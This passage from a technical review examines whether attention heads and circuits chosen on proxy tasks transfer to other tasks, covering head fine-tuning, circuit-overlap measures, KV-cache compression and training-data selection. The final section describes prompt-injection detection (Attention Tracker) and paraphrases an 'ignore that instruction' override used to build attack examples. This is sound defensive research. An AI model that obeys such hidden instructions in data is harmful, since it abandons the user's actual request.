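In a further experiment, Park and colleagues replaced the task embeddings with random vectors and learned only the values of α. Accuracy over the 57 tasks was still 82.9%, compared with 90.0% for the full method. The choice of heads alone can therefore convey much of the task to the model. A selection learned for picking verbs may favour verbs even when the embedding comes from the adjective task. The poor results would then be evidence about how the selections steer the model, and weaker evidence about which heads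 it normally uses.

The selections are also much larger than the lists in most other studies. Each contains about half the model's heads, so two random selections would share about half their heads. The experiment provides little evidence about whether a list of 10 or 50 heads would transfer.

### Fine-tuning heads chosen on another dataset

In an earlier study, *LoFiT* (2024), Yin, Ye and Durrett found that attention heads selected for one task can be a poor choice for another. They fine-tuned only 3% of a model's heads. To choose them, they trained factors that scale each head's output and selected the heads whose factors had changed most. They then discarded the factors and trained a vector to add to each chosen head's output, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

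The experiments used three datasets: TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions; MQuAKE, whose questions ask what would follow from an imagined fact; and CLUTRR, whose questions ask how members of a family are related. In the transfer tests, the heads were chosen on one dataset and the added vectors were trained on another. The table gives accuracy after training on TruthfulQA or MQuAKE.

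| Heads chosen on | TruthfulQA, Gemma 7B | TruthfulQA, Llama 2 7B | TruthfulQA, Llama 2 13B | MQuAKE, Gemma 7B | MQuAKE, Llama 2 7B | MQuAKE, Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 60.5 | 58.1 | 56.7 | 67.3 | 72.7 | 73.4 |
| MQuAKE | 54.7 | 45.8 | 49.0 | 69.4 | 73.4 | 76.2 |
| CLUTRR | 55.2 | 47.1 | 51.2 | 68.9 | 71.3 | 71.4 |
| At random | 55.2 | 46.6 | 54.3 | 65.2 | 71.9 | 67.1 |

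On TruthfulQA, heads chosen on another dataset were no better than random heads in Gemma and Llama 2 7B, and 3 to 5 points worse in Llama 2 13B. On MQuAKE, they did better than random heads in five of six cases, but never as well as heads chosen on MQuAKE itself. On CLUTRR, the choice of heads made little difference. Random heads scored within 2 points of heads chosen on CLUTRR in every model, and slightly higher in Llama 2 13B. Yin and colleagues suggest that CLUTRR is easy enough to learn with almost any heads.

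Even random heads produced most of the improvement. Llama 2 7B scored 18.9% on MQuAKE before fine-tuning, and reached 71.9% with random heads and 73.4% with the best ones. Fine-tuning can evidently make many heads useful for a task, so these results are weak evidence about which heads the original model relies on.

Differences in training and scoring may also explain why heads transferred poorly to TruthfulQA. Yin and colleagues trained on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers for that dataset, but only on correct answers for the other two. They scored TruthfulQA by the model's choice among several given answers, whereas the other datasets required the model to write the answer. The heads chosen on TruthfulQA may be suited to comparing answers as well as to producing truthful ones.

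Heads didn't always transfer better between datasets that shared a training method. In both Llama models, the heads chosen on TruthfulQA worked better for MQuAKE than those chosen on CLUTRR, even though MQuAKE and CLUTRR used the same training method and both required two steps of reasoning.

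## Measurements of circuit overlap across tasks and prompt variants

In most of the experiments above, researchers found components on one task and intervened on them in another. It takes less work to find a circuit separately for each task and measure how much the circuits overlap. Some researchers count shared components and others count shared connections between components, but both counts measure only ranking transfer.

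### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani argue that, besides mattering for its task, a circuit should be consistent, meaning that most of the same components recur across examples of the task, and specific, meaning that unrelated tasks have different circuits. They measured both properties in five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with two to four billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, colour questions, and the easy and challenge parts of ARC.

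For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit S contains every component that appears in at least half of these example circuits C_i. Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit:

reuse = average of |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

To measure specificity, they zero-ablated a whole circuit and recorded the drop in accuracy on 200 new examples:

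specificity gap = drop on task A from ablating A's circuit − average drop on A from ablating the other tasks' circuits

For instance, if ablating the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points and ablating the other five circuits lowers it by 58 points on average, the gap is only 2 points.

The analysis was run on attention heads and whole MLP blocks, then on individual MLP neurons. It also used two scoring methods. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and clean prompts, and relevance patching replaces the gradient with a different backward signal.

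| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent across a task's examples but barely specific to the task. Ablating a task's circuit usually hurt performance more than ablating random components, but ablating another task's circuit hurt it nearly as much. Few neurons recurred across a task's examples, but ablating those few hurt that task much more than the others. The exception was the indirect object task, where ablating the neurons found for it left accuracy unchanged.

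Mean ablation led to the same conclusions as zero ablation. A preliminary test in Gemma-2-2B also used features, which are directions in a model's activations that a separate network learns to identify. Features behaved much like neurons, so switching to them did not produce circuits with both properties.

#### What the shared components are

The circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, compared with 0.23 for the circuits that the two scoring methods found for the same task. A high index between the circuits of a proxy task and a target task may therefore partly reflect the use of the same method on both.

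In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads belonged to all six task circuits. One of the heads gave 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt. The other two attended to whichever tokens were relevant to the task. Li and Subramani treat this as preliminary evidence that the shared components perform general functions, but they did not analyse what the MLP blocks do.

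Circuits made mostly of MLP blocks can overlap heavily almost regardless of the task, because a model has so few of these blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, so the top 10% is about 23 components. If all 23 were MLP blocks, any two circuits would share at least 20 of the 26, giving an index of at least 0.77. The actual circuits were close to this: MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits that integrated gradients found in the two Gemma models. The low specificity in the table is therefore strong evidence about circuits that include MLP blocks, but much weaker evidence about lists of attention heads.

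Circuits can also overlap because, as Li and Subramani point out, a single head or MLP block can carry many unrelated features, so two tasks may use the same component for different purposes. The index alone can't be used to tell whether two tasks share a procedure, use the same component differently, or both rely on a component that every task needs. Merullo and colleagues had a third, less similar task to compare with their two copying tasks, but this check isn't possible in a study of only two tasks.

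Li and Subramani also split each pair of circuits into shared and unshared parts and ablated each part separately. Ablating the unshared components usually hurt other tasks as much as the task they were found for. Addition was the exception. Ablating the components found only for addition removed 95% of accuracy on that task and 25% on the others. So a proxy task can have components specific to it even when average specificity is low.

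### One circuit from two mechanisms

The usual search averages each component's or connection's score over all the examples, which assumes that the model handles every example in the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested this assumption by mixing tasks, including addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, then says what box D contains.

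The researchers measured faithfulness, the share of the model's logit difference that a circuit reproduces when everything outside it receives corrupted input. A circuit that scores 1 matches the whole model, and one that scores 0 does no better than corrupting everything. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with circuits containing 5% of the connections.

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
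|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit worked on the other task, but the circuit from the mixture worked on both. Of the mixture circuit's connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The mixture circuit was mostly a combination of two circuits, which was not apparent from its high faithfulness.

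This can also happen by accident when a proxy task has more than one solution. Suppose some questions in a lookup task repeat words from the planted fact and others paraphrase it. If the model uses different heads for the two kinds of question, the search returns both sets in one list. Ablating all the heads on that list would harm performance on a target task that requires only word matching, and the researcher might conclude that the paraphrase heads also transfer. If the list has a fixed length, it may also leave out heads used for the rarer kind of question.

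#### Variants of a single task

The researchers then changed the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks without changing the rule. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models by testing each variant's circuit on the other variant's prompts. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one in 86, and neither in seven. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's circuit for retrieving the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position but 0.27 on the eighth.

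Entity binding supplied 101 of the 136 pairs, so these counts mostly reflect that one task. Even a fairly small loss could make a pair fail if it was larger than the estimated noise.

Overlap was a poor predictor of which circuits would transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs of circuits that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for pairs in which neither circuit transferred. A researcher could not tell from an index of 0.5 alone which group a pair belonged to.

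#### Grouping examples before averaging

The proposed remedy is to group similar examples, then search for a circuit within each group as usual. For each example, the method records which connections account for 99% of the total attribution and compresses this record to 20 numbers. A standard clustering algorithm then groups the examples by these numbers.

In GPT-2 small, this method divided a mixture of indirect-object sentences and repeated sequences into seven clusters, none of which contained both tasks. It also worked fairly well on the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit had transferred. At least 87% of the examples were in a cluster dominated by one variant. In four of the seven pairs, the circuits clearly worked on different variants, compared with two of the seven for random groups.

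For the other 129 pairs, however, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups. The researchers also set the number of clusters to the number of variants, but someone studying an unfamiliar proxy task would not know how many variants there are. Clustering is therefore most useful for suggesting which examples to compare, and a researcher still has to test each group's circuit on the other groups.

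### Different circuits for the same computation

Low overlap can be just as misleading. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the task the same and varied only how common the words were in the training data. The model saw five unrelated words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and had to predict the target next. The five conditions were four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and a control mixture. The researchers found three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models, 75 in total.

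Circuits from different bands differed only slightly more than circuits from the same band. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, the average Jaccard index was 0.366 between bands and 0.385 between two samples from the same band. Most of the apparent difference between circuits for rare and common words was variation from repeating the search.

#### Testing whether the computation is the same

The researchers tested whether connections found for one band helped only that band. They started with the connections common to all five conditions, then added others found for one band. Adding these raised accuracy in Pythia-1.4B by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest.

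They also replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output changed to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This is weaker evidence than the first test because the swap worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, where the residual stream may already contain the answer, however the model computed it.

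To check that their methods could detect a real difference, they used the small models trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Circuits for the same rule had an index of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models again found circuits that differed in structure but transferred well between bands.

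Low overlap therefore doesn't prove that a proxy's circuit will fail elsewhere. A model can have several ways to reach the same result, and small differences between samples may determine which one the search finds. But circuits that share a computation may still be incomplete. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common ones, while circuits found on common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. The pattern reversed in four of the five models on subject–verb agreement, so using rare words doesn't always produce circuits that transfer better.

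#### When different circuits also behave differently

By contrast, Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found little agreement among circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Mahale varied seven methodological choices, including the ablation method, the metric and the rule for circuit size, using only options from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04, and the circuits' behaviour agreed barely more than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). About 48% of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late layers.

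Differences in circuit size explain part of the low overlap. About a third of the circuits had ten connections, while others had thousands. Even if a ten-connection circuit lies entirely inside one with 200, their overlap index is only 0.05. But when Mahale compared circuits of equal size, the two circuits in 27% of pairs still differed in which part of the network was most involved.

The two studies asked different questions. The Pythia researchers kept one search method and used circuits that retained most of the model's accuracy, whereas Mahale changed the method and allowed very small circuits. Together, the studies show why researchers should test each circuit on the prompts used to find the other before interpreting a low overlap.

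### Whether stable circuits predict generalisation

If a model uses the same circuit on every part of a task, it may be following a general rule. Sun (2025) tested this idea in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*. Sun scored every connection by how much ablating it would change performance, then calculated the rank correlation between the scores for two subtasks. This method doesn't require an arbitrary cutoff for circuit membership, but it counts every connection equally, including the many thousands that barely affect the answer.

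Sun divided addition into 64 subtasks according to the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. In Gemma-2-2B, subtasks with correlations of at least 0.6 formed about five groups. Problems with a longer first number fell into a different group from problems with a longer second number, although the order doesn't affect the sum. Accuracy also differed with the order, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

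This fits the idea that unstable circuits accompany poor generalisation, but failure on a subtask may cause the attribution scores to differ, rather than the reverse. The experiment also compared only scores and accuracy, and did not test whether components from one group mattered in another.

Circuit stability is not always desirable, as Sun's second case shows. For Boolean expressions containing only "not", adding brackets doesn't change the answer, but phi-1.5 used measurably different circuits with and without them, and its accuracy fell by 40%. When expressions also contained "and", the circuits again differed, but accuracy was much more stable. Sun argues that different circuits are appropriate there because brackets can change the order of evaluation. This is debatable because a general procedure for reading brackets could use the same components throughout. Researchers who use stability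 as a test should decide beforehand which subtasks ought to share a circuit.

In the third case, two larger models classified statements about sport as plausible or implausible. Writing out a chain of thought raised both accuracy and the similarity between circuits found using five random parts of the dataset. As Sun acknowledges, random parts are not real subtasks, so this comparison measures how sensitive the circuits are to the sample.

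### Changing the wording

Rewording a prompt can leave the circuit almost unchanged or replace most of it. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied models that rate text, for example by scoring its grammar from 1 to 5. It compared the circuit for the original instruction with the circuit for a reworded one. On one task in Qwen2.5-7B, the two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.75. Circuits found on two halves of the same data had an index of 0.65 to 0.70, so rewording changed the circuit no more than using different examples did.

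By contrast, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates formed two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and almost none between them. These templates changed the sentence the model had to process, which may affect the circuit more than rewording an instruction does. The researchers conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because nobody can test every wording. However, the Pythia results suggest that low overlap between templates does not by itself show that the model is performing a different computation.

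Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, try to make the search more stable by averaging the gradients of the model's weights over five paraphrases of each of 100 examples. They then find the directions that these averages share within each layer, and give high scores to heads that contribute strongly to those directions. The method ranks heads without using corrupted prompts. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, its top 26 heads included 16 of the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified.

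That number stayed between 15 and 16 with anywhere from two to 15 paraphrases, so the ranking is not sensitive to the number of paraphrases. A direct test of stability would instead compare heads found with separate sets of wordings. As with any mixed dataset, if the model uses different mechanisms for two wordings, averaging could also produce a stable list that combines heads from both.

The same method found nine heads in the first three layers of GPT-2 small that seemed to matter for all 12 tasks in the study. Projecting the model's activations onto directions associated with these heads improved the logit difference on every task. A similar set in Pythia-160M had no significant effect on any task, so each model has to be checked for such general-purpose heads.

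### Four checks for a proxy task

The first check is to repeat the search on a new sample of prompts, which shows how much overlap to expect when only the sample changes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends keeping the connections that appear in most repetitions. The expected overlap varies greatly between methods and units. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports overlap indices of 0.80 to 0.92 between components found with different random seeds, far above the 0.385 for connections in Pythia-1.4B. The effect of an intervention may also be more stable than the circuit it is based on. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), circuits from two samples had an overlap index of 0.58 on one task and 0.77 on another, but the steering vectors built from them were nearly the same and changed the model's behaviour by similar amounts.

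The second check is to reword the prompts and compare the result with both the resampling overlap and chance:

relative overlap = (J between wordings − J by chance) / (J between samples − J by chance)

A value near 1 means that rewording matters no more than resampling, and a value near 0 means that the overlap is close to chance. The same calculation works for other changes to the prompt. For the Pythia-1.4B frequency bands, with a chance index of about 0.014, the result is (0.366 − 0.014) / (0.385 − 0.014) = 0.95. For the models trained on two rules, with a chance index of 0.141, it is (0.211 − 0.141) / (0.789 − 0.141) = 0.11. The first pair of conditions shared a computation and the second did not, but the raw indices of 0.366 and 0.211 are much closer together than 0.95 and 0.11.

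Third, the researcher should divide the proxy task into subtasks and run each subtask's circuit on the others. A lookup task can usefully be divided by the position of the fact, the number of similar facts nearby, and whether the question repeats the fact's words. If a circuit fails on another subtask, the researcher can report a separate list of components for each subtask or limit the claim to the prompts on which the circuit works.

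The fourth check is an unrelated control task with a similar prompt and answer format. For the lookup task, the control could be naming the language of the same long document. If ablating the lookup heads lowers accuracy by 30 points on the target task and 28 on the control, most of the damage is probably general, even if ablating random heads causes almost none. If accuracy on the control falls by only 3 points, a specific link between the proxy and the target is much more likely. Accuracy on the control has to start well above chance, since a model that is guessing has little accuracy to lose.

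## Components chosen on a proxy task and used on evaluation suites

Some researchers choose a list of attention heads once on a small task, then use the list to save memory, train a model or detect attacks. They measure the result on an evaluation suite, a large collection of tests. A good result shows that the choice was useful, but it is weaker evidence of why, because heads that matter for almost any task could produce the same result.

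### Passkeys and the memory of long documents

When a transformer reads a text, each head stores a key vector and a value vector for every token so that later tokens can attend to it. This KV cache grows with the text. Llama-3-8B needs about 137 gigabytes for a million tokens, more than one large graphics processor holds. *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reduced the cache by letting only some heads store vectors for every token. The other heads store them for the most recent tokens and the first few, which many heads attend to by default.

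To choose the heads, they gave each one a gate α between 0 and 1:

head output = α · (output with the whole text) + (1 − α) · (output with first and recent tokens only)

All gates start at 1. Training adjusts the gates, leaves the model's own parameters fixed, and minimises

loss = squared change in the model's final hidden vectors + 0.05 · Σ α

The first term penalises any departure from the original model, and the second pushes the gates towards 0. After 2,000 steps, the heads with the highest gates keep the whole text. A retrieval head in this sense is one that changes the model's output when it loses the middle of the text, whether or not it copies anything.

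Xiao and colleagues used passkey recall as the proxy task. They placed ten passkeys, each a random 32-word sequence, in a long text and asked the model to repeat them at the end. They calculated the first term of the loss only on the passkey tokens.

#### Why a narrow task can give a sharper signal

Xiao and colleagues argue that ordinary text is of little use for identifying which heads need distant context, because a model can predict most tokens from the words just before them. This can distort a ranking of heads by average error. Suppose 1% of tokens depend on something far back. Restricting head A adds 1.0 to the error on those tokens and nothing elsewhere, which averages to 0.01 over all tokens. Restricting head B adds 0.02 to the error on every token, for reasons unrelated to retrieval, so B ranks above A.

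On ordinary text, component B ranks above component A, and a penalty of 0.05 per open gate closes both gates. On passkey tokens, A's effect is 1.0 and B's is still 0.02, so only A's gate stays open. Lowering the penalty on ordinary text wouldn't select A alone, because any penalty low enough to keep A's gate open would keep B's open too.

The search can find only the heads needed to retrieve passkeys, so it may miss heads that other tasks need. For example, a head that helps a model follow an argument across several chapters may contribute nothing to repeating random words, in which case its gate would close.

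#### Results on LongBench

Xiao and colleagues tested the method on LongBench, a suite of 21 long-context tasks that include question answering, summarisation and code completion. They kept the whole text for 25% of the heads in a long-context Llama-2-7B and for 50% in a long-context Llama-3-8B. Llama-3 probably needs the larger share partly because its heads share stored keys and values in groups of four, so all four must keep the whole text if one does. If 10% of heads needed the whole text and were scattered at random, 34% of the groups would contain at least one of them.

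| Average LongBench score | Full cache | DuoAttention | H2O | TOVA | StreamingLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 25% of the cache | 37.5 | 34.5 | 26.8 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, 50% of the cache | 40.1 | 40.2 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 32.3 |

The three competing methods select tokens instead of heads. H2O and TOVA discard tokens that seem unimportant, and StreamingLLM restricts every head to the first and recent tokens.

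The averages hide large differences between tasks. In Llama-2, the score for summarising dialogues fell from 42.1 to 33.1, and one English question-answering score fell from 34.0 to 25.5, while another rose from 48.0 to 50.4. Some gains are unrelated to the choice of heads. On one code-completion task, all four methods scored higher than the full cache in Llama-3.

Short tests can be a weak check of the chosen components. With half the cache, Llama-3-70B scored 79.4% on MMLU using DuoAttention, the same as with the full cache. But it still scored 77.5% using StreamingLLM, which keeps only the first few and most recent tokens, so answering MMLU questions requires little distant text. The Python problems in MBPP are more informative, since the model scored 47.9% with the full cache, 47.1% with DuoAttention and only 5.6% with StreamingLLM.

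#### Other ways to choose the heads

Xiao and colleagues compared their gates, which were learned from passkey data, with two alternatives in Mistral-7B. One alternative chose heads by their attention patterns on the same passkey data. The other learned gates from ordinary text, with a language-modelling loss on every token. The passkey gates did clearly better than both.

The first comparison is good evidence that measuring a change in output works better than inspecting attention, because the data stayed the same. The second changed both the text and the tokens counted in the loss. More importantly, Xiao and colleagues scored these comparisons only on passkey retrieval and MMLU. Passkey retrieval is nearly the same task they used to learn the winning gates, so the result doesn't show that passkeys are a better proxy for the varied tasks in LongBench.

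The closest comparison on LongBench is with FastGen, which uses each head's attention patterns to decide what that head may discard. On the 16 tasks that FastGen could run with Llama-3, it averaged 32.8 and DuoAttention averaged 40.0. But the two methods also discard tokens by different rules, so the gap may not come only from how they choose heads. Xiao and colleagues report no LongBench score for a random half of the heads, which would show how much the choice matters when a model keeps so many.

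### Heads that sustain long reasoning

A model that reasons at length has to use its own earlier output as well as the prompt. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?*, found that DuoAttention worked much less well on such models. An ordinary Llama-3.1-8B and a version trained to reason scored about equally on MBPP with a full cache, but compression lowered the reasoning version's score far more.

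Their method, RLKV, keeps the gates and replaces the passkeys with mathematics problems. With the gates partly closed, the model writes four complete solutions to each problem and receives a reward for each correct final answer. Reinforcement learning adjusts the gates to increase the reward, while a penalty pushes their values towards 0.

The search succeeded only when the model could do the task, as expected from the argument for reliable elicitation. Du and colleagues used 3,000 problems that each model had already solved in at most 8,000 tokens, because rewards on harder problems were rare and unstable. They also reduced the penalty whenever the reward dropped. Without this reduction, the closing gates made the model fail, the reward disappeared, and the penalty closed the remaining gates.

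The table shows the reasoning version of Llama with 60% of its heads restricted.

| Percentage correct | Full cache | Heads chosen on passkeys | Heads chosen on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 89.2 | 77.8 | 79.5 |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 83.0 | 69.0 | 78.0 |
| AIME 2024, harder competition mathematics | 36.7 | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| MBPP, programming | 62.6 | 40.4 | 51.8 |
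| MMLU-Pro, chemistry | 45.8 | 30.4 | 37.8 |
| LongReason, reasoning over 64,000 tokens | 49.3 | 35.3 | 45.3 |

The AIME figures cover only 30 problems, so the difference is between two correct answers and six. The LongReason result is more surprising, because long prompts should favour the passkey heads. The advantage over the passkey heads was smaller in Qwen-3-4B-Thinking, at 58.3% against 55.5%, and the passkey heads did slightly better when only 20% of that model's heads were restricted.

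Du and colleagues also restricted heads in the order each method ranked them, most important first, and in random order. In the reasoning versions of Llama and Qwen-2.5, accuracy fell much faster when they restricted the mathematics heads than when they restricted the passkey heads or random heads. In Qwen-3-4B-Thinking, it fell about equally fast for the mathematics and passkey heads. Restricting passkey heads mostly made models write until they ran out of space, while restricting mathematics heads mostly made them repeat themselves or give wrong answers.

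This is good evidence that a retrieval proxy can miss heads that sustain long reasoning. Repeating a passkey doesn't require a model to build on its own earlier steps, so a passkey search doesn't select for heads that help with this. However, RLKV differs from DuoAttention in its objective as well as its task. DuoAttention compares hidden vectors on a fixed text, while RLKV scores a whole solution, in which early errors can accumulate. Applying reinforcement learning to passkeys would show how much of the improvement comes from the task. Du and colleagues also describe PruLong, which learns gates from long natural text, but did not test it.

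The number of tokens the other heads can keep also affects which heads seem to need the whole text. When 60% of Llama's heads were limited to the first 16 and most recent 64 tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 was 75.0%. Doubling both limits raised it to 80.4%, close to the 80.8% with a full cache in the same test.

### Training a model to prefer its retrieval heads

RetMask, the method in *From Interpretability to Performance*, uses attention heads to improve a model instead of compressing it. It selects heads by their copying score on the proxy task, the needle-in-a-haystack test, with a threshold of 0.1 for Llama and 0.05 for the other models. It disables the heads that score above the threshold and collects the damaged model's answers to about 294,000 chat prompts. It then trains the intact model to prefer its own answers to the damaged model's.

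The evaluation suite, HELMET, covers seven types of long-context task. The training prompts for Llama averaged only 64 tokens, so any gain on HELMET's long inputs had to carry over from training on short ones. The table includes a control with an equal number of non-retrieval heads disabled.

| HELMET score | Input length | Before training | RetMask | Other heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,000 | 46.4 | 48.7 | 47.2 |
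| Qwen3-8B | 128,000 | 44.7 | 45.6 | 45.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 64,000 | 25.0 | 25.6 | 23.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 64,000 | 35.1 | 35.5 | 34.3 |

Training with other heads also produced about a third of Llama's gain and most of Qwen's. In the Olmo models, this control lowered the score, so their small gains are better evidence for the role of the retrieval heads. A second control used heads drawn at random from the whole model. For Qwen, the paper gives this second control's score as 45.9 in one place and 45.4 in another, and the separate task scores average 44.9, so it is unclear whether RetMask did better than this control.

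The type of task mattered more than the average suggests. These are Llama's scores at 128,000 tokens:

| Type of task | Before training | RetMask | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing with citations | 3.1 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Re-ranking passages | 13.7 | 18.2 | 10.8 |
| Summarisation | 27.8 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| Questions about long documents | 42.7 | 43.8 | 41.3 |
| Answering from retrieved passages | 58.6 | 59.7 | 59.3 |
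| Learning from many examples | 83.8 | 84.9 | 83.5 |
| Synthetic recall | 95.1 | 95.4 | 96.4 |

Summarisation had the largest gain, but disabling random heads improved it slightly more, so the retrieval heads can't explain that gain. They probably do explain the gains in citation and re-ranking, which recurred with a different set of chat prompts. The citation gain is 70% in relative terms but only about two points, because the starting score was low. Recall, the task most like the needle test, had little room to improve.

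The controls disable the same number of heads but don't match how much worse the answers become. Disabling 40 retrieval heads may produce worse answers than disabling 40 others, and worse answers may be more useful as the bad examples in training. Two other comparisons count against this explanation. Llama scored 47.5 when the bad examples were a smaller model's answers and 46.1 when they were its own low-quality answers. But neither comparison exactly matches the drop in answer quality, and each result comes from one training run.

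The choice of threshold probably favours RetMask a little, because the researchers made it using HELMET itself. They tried 0.05 and 0.1 for each model, with a cheaper scoring method, and reported results for the better one. In that trial, Qwen gained 1.2 points with the chosen threshold and 0.2 with the other, while Olmo-3-7B-Think lost half a point with the rejected one.

They did not try another proxy. They list detection on real-world data as future work, and query-focused retrieval heads and LOCOS heads would both be natural candidates. They also report that models gained more when a few heads did most of the copying, but this pattern is based on four models.

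### Subtracting the effect on easy arithmetic

Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitLens*, tried to separate heads for reasoning from heads that any mathematics needs. They zeroed each of the 784 heads in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured how much this raised the model's prediction loss on 50 olympiad-style problems and 50 one-step sums:

score = rise on olympiad problems − 0.5 · rise on easy sums

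The two rises correlated at about 0.75, so ranking heads by the first alone would favour many that also matter for easy sums. Leaving out the subtraction changed the list substantially; the new list had a Jaccard index of 0.48 with the original.

But subtracting half of the loss increase on sums removes only part of a head's general importance. A head that adds 2.0 to the loss on both olympiad problems and sums scores 1.0. A head that adds 0.8 on olympiad problems and nothing on sums scores 0.8, so it ranks lower even though it is more specific. Chen and colleagues found one head in the first layer that strongly affected both sets and scored 4.8 times as high as the next head. They excluded it by hand, which left 46 heads.

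#### What the stability figures establish

Chen and colleagues repeated the search with three samples of problems. The resulting lists of heads had Jaccard indices of 0.89 to 0.92, compared with about 0.03 for random lists, so another sample of the same two kinds of problem would probably give almost the same heads.

Olympiad problems differ from one-step sums in length, vocabulary and notation as well as in reasoning, and these differences recur in every sample. A head that helps a model read long mathematical text could therefore be selected every time, so repeated selection doesn't show that the heads cause reasoning.

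When Chen and colleagues zeroed all 46 heads, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 81.2% to 0.2%. Between 73% and 88% of outputs contained no answer that the scoring program could read. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads are critical to writing mathematics but don't claim that the heads form a circuit specific to reasoning.

#### Using the heads to choose training problems

Chen and colleagues' practical aim was to choose problems for reinforcement learning. They measured the size of the 46 heads' outputs as the model read each of 17,186 problems, and corrected for text length. They then trained separate copies of the model on four sets, each containing a tenth of the problems: those with the largest outputs, those from the middle, those with the smallest, and a random selection.

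Chen and colleagues found that training on the problems with the smallest outputs gave the best results on three of the five main benchmarks. They were testing the intuitive idea that problems with the largest outputs make the best training data. Compared with random problems, those with the smallest outputs raised accuracy by 2.0 points on GSM8K, 2.9 on the university-level Minerva set and 1.6 on OlympiadBench, but lowered it by 0.6 points on MATH-500 and 1.6 on AIME 2024. The gains depended heavily on one of the five training runs, without which the GSM8K gain is about 1.0 point.

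The pattern did not hold everywhere. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using the problems with the largest outputs gave better results on most benchmarks. When the collection contained only olympiad problems, the choice of problems made no detectable difference.

The random-head control doesn't test the main result. Chen and colleagues trained on the problems with the largest outputs from 46 random heads and got 85.7% on GSM8K. Training on the problems with the largest outputs from the chosen heads gave 84.3%, and training on the successful problems with the smallest outputs from those heads gave 85.8%. Results with random heads varied more between runs, but a direct comparison would require training on the problems with the smallest outputs from random heads, which Chen and colleagues did not do.

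Chen and colleagues also tested whether zeroing the 46 heads after training removed the advantage of the best problems. It did, but the trained models then scored close to zero, which left no room for an advantage. Compared with six random sets of heads from the same layers, the chosen set removed the most of the advantage on Minerva but ranked third on GSM8K and OlympiadBench. They did not try a different proxy. They varied the weight of the subtraction and measured how this changed the lists, but not how it changed the trained models.

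### Heads for detecting prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in text that a model is supposed to treat as data, such as an email that tells the model to ignore the user's request. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, observed that during an attack some heads attend less to the original instruction. They keep a head if

normal mean − 4 · normal spread > attack mean + 4 · attack spread

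where the means are the attention from the last token to the instruction and the spreads are standard deviations. For example, with means of 0.60 and 0.20 and spreads of 0.04 and 0.05, the two sides are 0.44 and 0.40, so the head qualifies. Averaging the attention of these heads gives a focus score, and a low score indicates an attack.

Hung and colleagues built a very simple proxy task from 30 random sentences written by GPT-4 and an instruction to say a random word. For the attack examples, they added a request to ignore that instruction and say something else. In Llama-3-8B, the selection rule kept about three of 1,024 attention heads.

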